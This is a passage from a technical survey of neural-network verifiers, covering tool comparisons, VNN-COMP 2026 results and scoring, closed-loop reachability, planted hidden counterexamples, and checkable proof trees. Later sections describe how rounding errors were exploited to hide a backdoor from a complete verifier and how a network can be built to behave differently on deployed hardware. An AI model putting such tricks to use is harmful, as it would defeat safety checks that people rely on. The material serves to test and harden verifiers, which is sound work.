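The table combines tool descriptions from Ladner and colleagues with those in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Marabou didn't compete in 2026, and its entry follows *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025), which tested an older version.

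| Tool | Method | Layers and activations | Complete for | Hardware | Licences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound, cutting planes | Convolutional, residual, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and others | ReLU | CPU or GPU | Gurobi for some tasks |
| Marabou | SMT with simplex | ReLU, sigmoid, max pooling | ReLU, max pooling | CPU | None |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with linear bounds | Convolutional, residual; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | ReLU | GPU | Gurobi |
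| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | Convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax | ReLU | CPU or GPU | Closed source; free for academic research |
| NNV | Star sets | Convolutional, recurrent, graph networks, image segmentation | ReLU, in exact mode | CPU for proofs | MATLAB |
| CORA | Zonotopes with input and neuron splitting | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Not claimed | GPU | MATLAB |
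| nnenum | Star sets at several levels of precision | Convolutional, some residual; ReLU only | ReLU | CPU | None; Gurobi optional |

"Complete" here means complete for networks computed in exact real-number arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim that its results also hold for floating-point arithmetic, but only when PyRAT runs on a CPU. The next section covers wrong answers from these tools, and "Checkable proofs for neural-network verification" covers the evidence they can supply.

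A verifier may accept a type of layer but still fail to verify networks that use it. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers to check whether small changes to an image could change its label. Marabou was the only CPU-based tool that accepted networks with max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. On those networks, it solved 5 of 400 tasks with handwritten digits and none of 100 with small colour photographs.

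GPU-based tools did much better on ReLU networks for colour photographs. Between them, the three GPU tools solved 2,364 of the 2,500 tasks, and the five CPU tools solved 972. On digit networks with tanh, VeriNet, which runs on a CPU, solved 556 of 600 tasks, while the GPU tools solved 319. The tested versions date from around 2022, so these numbers are out of date. König's main finding, that the best tools often solve different tasks, is still a reason to try at least two on one's own network.

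### ONNX and VNN-LIB

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operations, along with their weights. Engineers can use the same file to run the network, so they don't have to translate it by hand for the verifier. The property is in a separate file. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the search for a violation of y ≤ 2.5 looks like this, apart from a first line with the version number:

```
(declare-network net
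  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 2.5))
```

The type `real` lets the tool treat the network as a function over real numbers. Roy and colleagues describe this as explicit permission for a result that may be wrong for the running network. If the file uses `float32` instead, the query is about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A reviewer can therefore tell from the type which claim the tool was asked to prove. The language also rejects formulas that mix number types.

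VNN-LIB 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output. Users worked around the format's limits by changing the network. In one set of competition tasks, the output had to stay close to a linear function of the input. The researchers could not write this in the property file, so they added connections that copied the inputs to the output. Others built sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions. The verifier then proves a property of the modified network instead of the deployed one, so users must also trust the conversion.

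Version 2.0 removes much of the need for this. A query can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values inside a network. `equal-to` declares a second copy of the same network, and `isomorphic-to` declares a network with the same structure but different weights. A solver can use this information to transfer bounds from one network to the other.

Version 2.0 does not define what the network file means, but it lists what a network format must define, such as its number types and the function that each network computes. Until someone supplies these definitions for a given version of ONNX, two tools can interpret the same operation differently. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 most tools could read most of the new files and used the 1.0 version, which has no number types, when a file contained something they did not recognize.

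### What a property can say

The most common property is local robustness, which is robustness around a chosen input. For images, it usually means that the original label keeps the highest score whenever each pixel changes by at most ε.

A monotonicity property relates two runs of the same network. In the braking example, an engineer might require that a shorter distance to the obstacle never reduces the braking force. The small network's output never falls when x1 rises, but it isn't monotone in x2. At x1 = 0, raising x2 from −1 to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. A user can state this kind of property directly with `equal-to`.

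Input-output rules limit a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Collins Aerospace supplied a set of tasks for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. The "if-then" rules in these tasks require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the sensor values lie in given ranges. Properties can also relate different networks, for instance by requiring that a compressed network's output never differ from the original's by more than a set amount.

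"The network recognises pedestrians" doesn't fit any of these forms. The specification would need a formula that is true of exactly those pixel values that show a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, which is why engineers train a network instead. Local robustness is only a partial substitute. It applies only to small neighbourhoods of chosen images, and a network that labels every image "road" is perfectly robust. In one set of tasks about indoor robots, the neighbourhoods cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

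Some researchers define the input region with a second network that generates images. In one example, the generator takes a distance and four other numbers and draws a car at that distance, and the network being verified estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks the two networks together, so the property covers every image the generator can draw from the permitted inputs. Whether the result applies to real cameras depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, which no verifier checks.

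### Networks in a closed loop

When a neural network controls a machine, the important property usually concerns how the two behave together. *Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system can reach from a set of starting states. For each control period, the tool computes a set containing every command the network could give in the current set of states. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state these commands can lead to before the next period. If none of the sets of states contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time covered.

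The sets tend to grow because each step starts from the previous set and adds some error. If every step made the set 5% too wide, it would be more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps. Tools counter this by describing the sets more precisely. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, and CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. The tools also split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately.

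*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 control problems. The table shows some of the results, with running times in seconds.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.5 | Proved, 0.1 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 | Proved, 135 | Not proved | No result |
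| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 | Proved, 22 | Proved, 7.6 | Proved, 33 |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Unknown | No result |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4.1 | Proved, 0.6 | Proved, 4.1 | Violated |
| Airplane | Violated | Violated | Violated | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown | No result |

The cruise-control problem resembles the braking-car problem. A car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down, and must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, but the proof covers only starting speeds that vary by 0.2 metres per second and a controller with five layers of 20 neurons. A real system would need many such proofs.

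The robot-navigation results show that training can greatly affect verification time. Both controllers are the same size, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one.

On harder problems, some tools succeeded only after shrinking the starting set. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only after cutting each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach's proof covers ranges only a hundredth as wide as required.

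The pendulum results conflict because the tools analysed different systems. immrax assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously, whereas the problem specifies an update every 0.05 seconds. Its proofs for the other problems rest on the same assumption, so they don't strictly apply to a controller that runs at fixed intervals. The tools also simplified a collision-avoidance problem. The pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step, but the tools considered only one, either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest together at that moment. Neither approach covers every sequence of decisions the pilot could make.

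All the controllers in these problems have fewer than 1,000 neurons and at most 12 inputs. Tools that check networks in isolation can accept far larger ones, including an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Closed-loop tools are therefore far from able to verify a car that steers by camera, and doing so would also require a model of what the camera sees.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Some methods for large networks give a probability instead of a proof. NNV offers one based on *conformal prediction*, which uses random samples to set a limit on the output. Suppose an engineer runs the small network on 999 random inputs and records the largest output. The chance that one more random input from the same distribution gives a larger output is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any network, however large, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network works.

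However, the largest recorded output will almost certainly lie slightly below the true maximum of 2, so some inputs will produce larger outputs. If a component fails on one input in a million, 999 samples will probably include no failures. The guarantee also depends on the distribution the samples were drawn from, and inputs from an attacker or an unusual traffic situation are not random draws from it.

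*Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that the network outputs most often. If one label has a high enough probability under the noise, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.25 and a probability of 99%, that size is about 0.58, measured as the straight-line distance between the two inputs. The theorem is exact, but for a large network the probability has to be estimated by sampling, so there is a small chance, often set at 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong. The robustness guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a product that runs the original network once per image doesn't have it.

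SobolBox uses sampling and optimisation to search for the network's largest and smallest outputs, without giving any probability that its answers are correct. It reports "unsat" if the values it finds don't violate the property, although it may have missed a more extreme value. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". A user who sees only "unsat" can't tell such an answer from a proof.

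## How neural-network verifiers are tested and where they give wrong answers

The main public test of network verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs all entrants on the same tasks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,618 tasks, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented servers of similar cost, and each team chose whether its server had a GPU.

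A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. As at SV-COMP, a tool that always guessed "unsat" would gain points only if it were right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of tasks gets 100. A negative total counts as zero, which limits how far wrong answers can lower a tool's score. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on a text-classification set and 8 on another. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 140 points more overall and finished third instead of fourth.

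The table shows the regular track, which had 3,373 of the tasks, as Ladner and colleagues report it.

| Tool | Score | "Unsat" accepted | Counterexamples accepted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
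| CORA | 1,056 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,001 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 985 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 451 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column combines false "unsat" answers with reports of a violation that came without a valid counterexample. The false "unsat" answers are more serious because they hide real violations, whereas an invalid counterexample only wastes the user's time. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so most of its 955 errors are probably of the less serious kind. ACT's three errors on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks were also false alarms, since other tools proved those properties.

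About 63% of α,β-CROWN's accepted answers were "unsat", which the organisers have no direct way to check.

### What makes a network hard to verify

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the tasks in the regular track, but the share varies widely between sets. The number of parameters explains little of this variation.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
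| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 36 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| Indoor robot camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
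| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

Five tools solved every task on the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so splitting the input region works well. The quadrotor network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck did well on it, and the next-best tool solved 9 of the 80 tasks. Its properties concern stability across whole regions of flight states rather than the neighbourhood of a single input.

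The size of the input region determines how many ReLUs can switch. In the small network, inputs of x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.1 give z1 = 0.6 and z2 = 0.4. If each input can change by up to 0.1, z1 and z2 change by at most 0.2 and stay positive. Both ReLUs then stay active, so the network is linear in this region and the tool doesn't need to split. If each input can change by up to 0.3, z2 ranges from −0.2 to 1, and its ReLU may need a split. Small regions explain much of the success on the indoor-robot networks, where the camera barely moves. They may also help with VGG16, because some of its tasks change a single pixel, although others change all 150,528 input values.

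Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. Wherever z is positive, ReLU(z) equals

ReLU(z − 0.6) − ReLU(0.6 − z) + 0.6

but for z between 0.4 and 0.8, the original ReLU never switches and both new ones do. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites networks in this spirit to make harder tests. On the 120 tasks in its set, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved everything, PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple solved 52.

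A network's training also affects how often verification times out. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On a wide network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, 14.3% of the images timed out. On a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, 1.3% did. Training for larger changes probably produces a simpler function, which is easier to verify but less accurate. The second network classified 58% of ordinary test images correctly and the first 85%.

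Verification timed out on 5% of the images across all six networks. Kaulen then picked 60 tasks for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60. The CIFAR-100 set also leaves out images that a basic version of CROWN can verify. A tool's competition score, whether low or high, therefore may not match its success rate on an engineer's own data.

The transformers in the table have only two or three layers, and they use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalisation. They classify about 60% of small colour photographs correctly. The tasks allow each colour value to change by 1/255, which is one brightness level. Commercial language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters, so these results don't show whether they can be verified.

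### Answers without proofs and a verifier written by an AI

SobolBox bases its "unsat" answers on sampling, so they are not proofs. The competition still accepted 204 of them and gave SobolBox full marks on two sets of tasks, tying it with α,β-CROWN. At most two of its "unsat" answers were scored as wrong, an error rate of no more than about 1%. Nearly all the accepted answers were for networks with two to five inputs, where dense sampling works well. Because a tool can have an excellent record in this competition without proving anything, a record of right answers is weak evidence that a tool is sound. NNV and n2v also include probabilistic methods, and the published totals don't separate those answers from proofs.

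Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code from a person's descriptions. It combines known techniques such as zonotopes, star sets and adjustable linear bounds with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. In the regular track it solved 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, with no recorded errors. Stony Brook's hand-written tool, nnenum, solved 1,378 and had 58 errors.

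This is strong evidence that an AI agent can write a capable verifier, but much weaker evidence that the verifier is sound. An agent that develops software against a set of tests will fix the errors those tests reveal, and the competition's older tasks have been public for years. A bug that no available test triggers would survive, as it could in hand-written code. People may also know less about how the program works than if they had written it themselves. If the verifier's answers came with checkable proofs, it would matter much less who or what wrote it ("Checkable proofs for neural-network verification").

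Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, a much simpler verifier, as a baseline. It looks for a counterexample by following the gradient, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. It never splits a problem into cases. Even so, it solved 46% of the regular track, including 149 of 150 tasks about malware detection. It solved only half of the tasks for the ACAS Xu networks, but several complete tools solved all of them. An engineer can run such a baseline first to find out whether a problem needs a more sophisticated verifier.

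### How the organisers decide who is right

For most tasks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation ("sat") must supply a counterexample. The organisers feed it to ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property, every tool that answered "unsat" (no violation) loses 150 points. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, the organisers treat "unsat" as correct.

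This procedure never accepts a violation that doesn't exist, apart from borderline cases, but it can accept a false "unsat" when all the tools miss the counterexample. The risk is greatest when tools share methods or code. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on, so a mistake in that library could give both the same false "unsat". Bright and vibecheck have their own code but use similar mathematics, so they would share any error in the published formulas.

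The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the vision-transformer tasks, warns that they may not reveal unsound tools. ACT answered "unsat" to all 200 and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN solved 123 and vibecheck 111. Because the team had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, a program that printed "unsat" every time would probably have scored as well as ACT.

ACT's other results give reason to doubt its 200 answers, although nobody has shown that any of them is wrong, and ACT may have a method that suits transformers. It proved 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. In a set of tasks built from logical formulas, 50 of the formulas had no solution. ACT proved this for 1 of them, while several tools proved it for all 50. ACT's result also lowered α,β-CROWN's score on the transformers from 100 to 61.5, because the organisers scale every score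 to the best tool, but the order at the top stayed the same.

SAT ReLU, the set built from formulas, avoids the problem of unknown answers because a SAT solver can settle the formulas easily. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random formulas, half with a solution and half without, and encoded each as a network. Four tools, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, got all 100 right. CORA made one error and SuperSimple made 14. These networks are artificial and have at most 35,000 parameters, so a perfect score doesn't rule out bugs that affect convolutions or larger networks.

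A developer can also look for bugs in a verifier without knowing any right answers. If the tool reports that a neuron's value always lies between 0 and 1, but the value is 1.2 in a run of the network, the bound is wrong. ACT has a built-in check that compares its computed bounds with sample runs. This check finds only errors that the samples expose.

### Planting hidden counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a more demanding test. Most verifiers start with a quick attack, and if it finds a counterexample, the part of the program that constructs proofs never runs. To test that part, the researchers trained networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points that attacks would miss, and a correct, stable answer almost everywhere else. If a verifier reports "unsat", running the network on one of those points shows that the verifier is wrong.

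The small network can illustrate why an attack misses such a point. Add this term to its output:

20,000 × [ReLU(x1 − 0.7) − 2 ReLU(x1 − 0.7001) + ReLU(x1 − 0.7002)]

The term is zero unless x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.7002, and it rises to 2 in the middle of that strip. At x1 = 0.7001 and x2 = 0, the output is about 3.4, so the property y ≤ 2.5 is false, but only about one random input in 20,000 violates it. Following the gradient doesn't help find a violation, because the new term is flat outside the strip. In a network with thousands of inputs, the planted region can be so small that random sampling will practically never hit it. A sound verifier still cannot prove the property, because its bounds have to enclose every output.

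The benchmark contained 206 planted counterexamples and exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. All three use published algorithms with soundness arguments, so the errors were probably in the programs or their handling of numbers. The group behind α,β-CROWN was involved in the benchmark and deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own tool.

VNN-COMP has since adopted the idea. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every SoundnessBench task in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so an "unsat" answer most likely meant a bug. A developer who knew this could have switched off "unsat" for the whole set. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties, and its 60 tasks produced these results:

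| Tool | "Unsat" accepted | Counterexamples accepted | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's attack found none of the counterexamples, which confirms that they are well hidden from standard methods. α,β-CROWN found the most, but its team also proposed the tasks, so this result is a poor measure of how well it would find counterexamples that someone else planted. Without its one error, it would have placed first on these tasks.

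The networks in the 2026 version use only simple layers and ReLU, so a bug in how a tool handles softmax or tanh would go unnoticed. The scoring also still relied on counterexamples that tools submitted. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include using known answers as ground truth and evaluating soundness more strictly.

### Rounding errors inside the verifier

Some wrong answers come from rounding rather than faulty logic. The order of operations can change a result, as with the 64-bit sum in "From 'verified' to 'safe'". 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can't store 2^24 + 1 exactly, so (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 gives 0, while 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) gives 1. Rounding can cause a wrong answer when it happens in the verifier's own calculations or in those of the network it is checking.

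Most verifiers calculate their bounds in floating point. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Suppose the exact upper bound on an output y is 2.50000001. Near 2.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, so the tool stores 2.5 and concludes that y ≤ 2.5, which doesn't follow from the exact bound. Tools can prevent this error with *outward rounding*, which rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. A tool that does this might fail to prove a property that holds with no margin, but its bounds always enclose the exact result.

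Around 2020, researchers showed that these errors could be exploited. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that a complete verifier had declared robust with almost no margin, then altered them within the permitted distance so that the running network misclassified them. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks whose weights caused large rounding errors inside a complete verifier, which let them hide a backdoor that the verifier missed. A tiny random change to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

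### The verified network and the deployed network

Even a verifier that made no rounding errors of its own could approve a dangerous network. Suppose an attacker adds a neuron that computes u = 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 and changes the small network's output to

y + 5(1 − u)

Over the real numbers, u is 1, the extra term vanishes and the output never exceeds 2, so a verifier can correctly prove that it stays below 2.5. On a chip that adds from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, u is 0 and the output is at least 5 for every input. If the chip combines the two large numbers first, the output stays below 2.5, as proved. This crude version would fail the first test on the affected chip, but an attacker could make the extra term depend on a rare input pattern.

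Outward rounding does not solve this problem. If a tool adds from left to right, it finds that 1 + 2^24 lies between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so u lies between 0 and 2, a range that includes both chips' results. If the tool subtracts the large numbers first, it finds that u is exactly 1, which is correct over the real numbers but excludes the 0 that the first chip produces. Szász and colleagues base their main argument on this difference between real-number results and deployed results. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong answers about these networks.

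A tool could allow for the rounding error from every possible order of additions, but that allowance would be large. For a neuron that adds 1,000 terms of size up to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case error is about 0.06, and later layers can amplify it. Real errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel. For an honestly trained network, it often makes sense to prove a slightly stronger property, such as y ≤ 2.49 instead of y ≤ 2.5. This margin covers ordinary rounding but does not protect against a network built to make the verifier give a wrong answer.

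PyRAT is the only entrant whose developers claim floating-point soundness, and the claim covers only runs on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a server without a GPU in the 2025 competition but on one with a GPU in 2026, so the guarantee may not cover those later results. The claim could mean that the bounds enclose the exact result despite PyRAT's own rounding, or that they enclose whatever the deployed program computes. A team that wants to rely on it should ask the developers which they mean, and for which order of operations.

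Quantisation creates a bigger difference between the verified network and the deployed one. To save memory and power, engineers often replace a network's 32-bit weights with 8-bit integers, which changes the function the network computes. If the small network's weight from x1 to z1 becomes 1.01, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1 gives y = 2.01. A proof that y ≤ 2 for the original network is then not valid for the deployed network, though y ≤ 2.5 still holds. It is safest to verify the quantised network itself.

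The traffic-sign networks are an extreme case of quantisation, with nearly all weights reduced to −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 tasks, and no tool proved any of the other nine. The best of these networks recognises 96% of German traffic signs, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal how easily small changes can fool it.

### Counterexamples on the borderline

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. In the small network, the maximum value of y is exactly 2, so the property y ≤ 2 is true. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the property. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an organiser would have accepted x1 = 1, x2 = 0, because its output of 2 is close enough to exceeding 2. A tool that answered "unsat" and one that answered "sat" could then both be judged correct.

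The rules for 2026 separate the two parts of the check. The input must lie inside the permitted region exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and sort the results into three groups:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that answered "unsat" lose points.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against anyone else.
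- In all other cases, the answer is wrong.

Two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory answers. In a set of 50 cruise-control tasks, the organisers accepted 34 "unsat" answers from α,β-CROWN and 17 counterexamples from PyRAT, without any penalties. That is 51 accepted answers for 50 tasks, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least one task. Both answers were probably accepted because of the tolerance rule.

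Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the exact value that most verifiers reason about, and another version or processor might change the verdict on a borderline input. Fixing the version makes the competition repeatable. A product's network will run on its own software and chip, so engineers should replay counterexamples there, including those that only just miss a violation.

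## Checkable proofs for neural-network verification

The organisers of VNN-COMP would need a certificate to check an unsat answer. For ReLU networks, the usual certificate is a *proof tree*, which records the verifier's case splits and ends each branch with a short calculation.

### A proof tree for the small network

The proof of y ≤ 2.5 in "How neural-network verifiers work" has three cases. In the third, both ReLUs are active, so y = 2x1. A violation would need y ≥ 2.5, but x1 is at most 1. Doubling the last constraint and adding all three gives 2.5 ≤ 2, so this case contains no violation. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 form a *Farkas vector*. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a vector exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

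A real proof starts from the network's own equations. With a1 and a2 for the outputs of the two ReLUs, these are:

- E1: x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
- E2: x1 − x2 − z2 = 0
- E3: a1 + a2 − y = 0

If the first ReLU is active, its output equals its input, which adds E4: z1 − a1 = 0. The second ReLU similarly adds E5: z2 − a2 = 0. An inactive ReLU has the output 0. The whole proof then fits into a table:

| Case | Equations to add | Sum | Largest value of the left-hand side |
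|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | E3 | a1 + a2 − y = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | E1, E3, E4 | x1 + x2 + a2 − y = 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | E1 to E5 | 2x1 − y = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

In each case, the left-hand side must equal 0 but can't exceed −0.5. The certificate only has to supply the equations' multipliers, which are all 0 or 1 here. The checker calculates the left-hand side's largest possible value itself, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one.

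Correct arithmetic in the leaves is not enough, so the checker must confirm three more things:

- The cases cover all inputs. A tree that split on z1 ≤ 0 and z1 ≥ 0.5 would miss every input in between. The checker therefore accepts a split only if its branches are the two cases of a ReLU in the network.
- Every derived bound has a justification. The first row uses a2 ≤ 2, which is not part of the original query. It follows from z2 ≤ 2, which E2 implies, and a rule that a ReLU's output can't exceed a non-negative upper bound on its input. The proof stores such a bound as a *lemma*, with a Farkas vector for z2 ≤ 2 and the name of the rule, which must be on a fixed list.
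- The equations match the network file and the property. Otherwise, the proof may be about a network with different weights.

Each leaf of a proof tree has a Farkas vector that is easy to check, but the tree can have a huge number of leaves. If every true property had a proof of polynomial size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

### Marabou's proofs

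*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for writing such proof trees, along with an implementation in Marabou. A verifier may tighten its bounds many thousands of times before it reaches a contradiction, and most of the intermediate bounds are irrelevant. Marabou therefore keeps only two vectors per variable, which record how the variable's current lower and upper bounds follow from the equations and the bounds at the start of the branch. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the difference between its two vectors is the Farkas vector for that leaf.

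The evaluation used the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with four properties each. Marabou returned unsat for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Producing the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than finding it.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. A proof tree is valid only if all its leaves are, so these rejections left 16 of the 113 queries without a valid proof. Isac and colleagues passed the rejected leaves to cvc5, which found each one unsat in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but its calculations were too imprecise for the proofs. Isac and colleagues suggest routinely using an SMT solver to repair proofs this way, since the solver's proof could replace the faulty leaf. If the solver supplies no proof, the user has to trust its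 answer for that leaf.

These proofs did not cover all of Marabou. The researchers switched off several of its methods for tightening bounds because they had not yet added proofs for them, so the 5.7% probably understates the slowdown. Marabou's preprocessing ran before proof production started, so an error in preprocessing or in reading the network file could lead to a valid proof about the wrong equations.

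### A verified checker

The checker for these proofs was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with Imarabou, which calculates with exact numbers. Imarabou is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover.

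The researchers proved two theorems about the checker in Imandra. The first states that if a combination of the constraints adds up to a contradiction, the constraints have no solution. The second connects these constraints to the linear part of the network query. Together, the theorems cover the arithmetic in the leaves of the proof tree. The researchers also proved some facts about how the checker handles splits and lemmas, but left a proof of the whole checker for future work. Users must still trust Imandra and the program that converts Marabou's output into its format.

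Exact checking doesn't require an exact certificate. Suppose rounding errors change the last multiplier in the third case of the small network from 1 to 0.999. The sum is then

2x1 − y − 0.001·z2 + 0.001·a2 = 0

As z2 is at least 0 and a2 is at most 2, the left-hand side can't exceed −0.498, which is still a contradiction. Marabou can therefore search quickly with floating-point numbers, and an exact checker will accept most of its proofs. But if the contradiction holds only by a very small margin, a small error can make the proof fail even though the property is true.

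Desmartin and colleagues compared their program with the C++ checker and found that theirs, though more reliable, scaled less well. They expect better data structures to help.

### Smaller proofs

Proofs can use up a computer's memory before the verifier has finished. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues reduced this problem in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) by deleting lemmas that the proof doesn't need. Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, their program works backwards from the leaf's Farkas vector and marks the lemmas the vector uses, then the lemmas that those depend on. The program can delete unmarked lemmas once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where they apply.

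A second step removes lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In the first case of the small network, the largest value is −0.5. If the query had already limited a2 to 2.4, removing the lemma a2 ≤ 2 would raise the largest value by only 0.4, to −0.1. This is still negative, so the proof wouldn't need the lemma.

The table shows averages before and after both steps. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, and times are in seconds.

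| Networks | Hidden neurons | Proof size | Checking time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 | 266 → 295 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 | 87 → 93 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | 1,278 → 1,583 |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | 61 → 60 |
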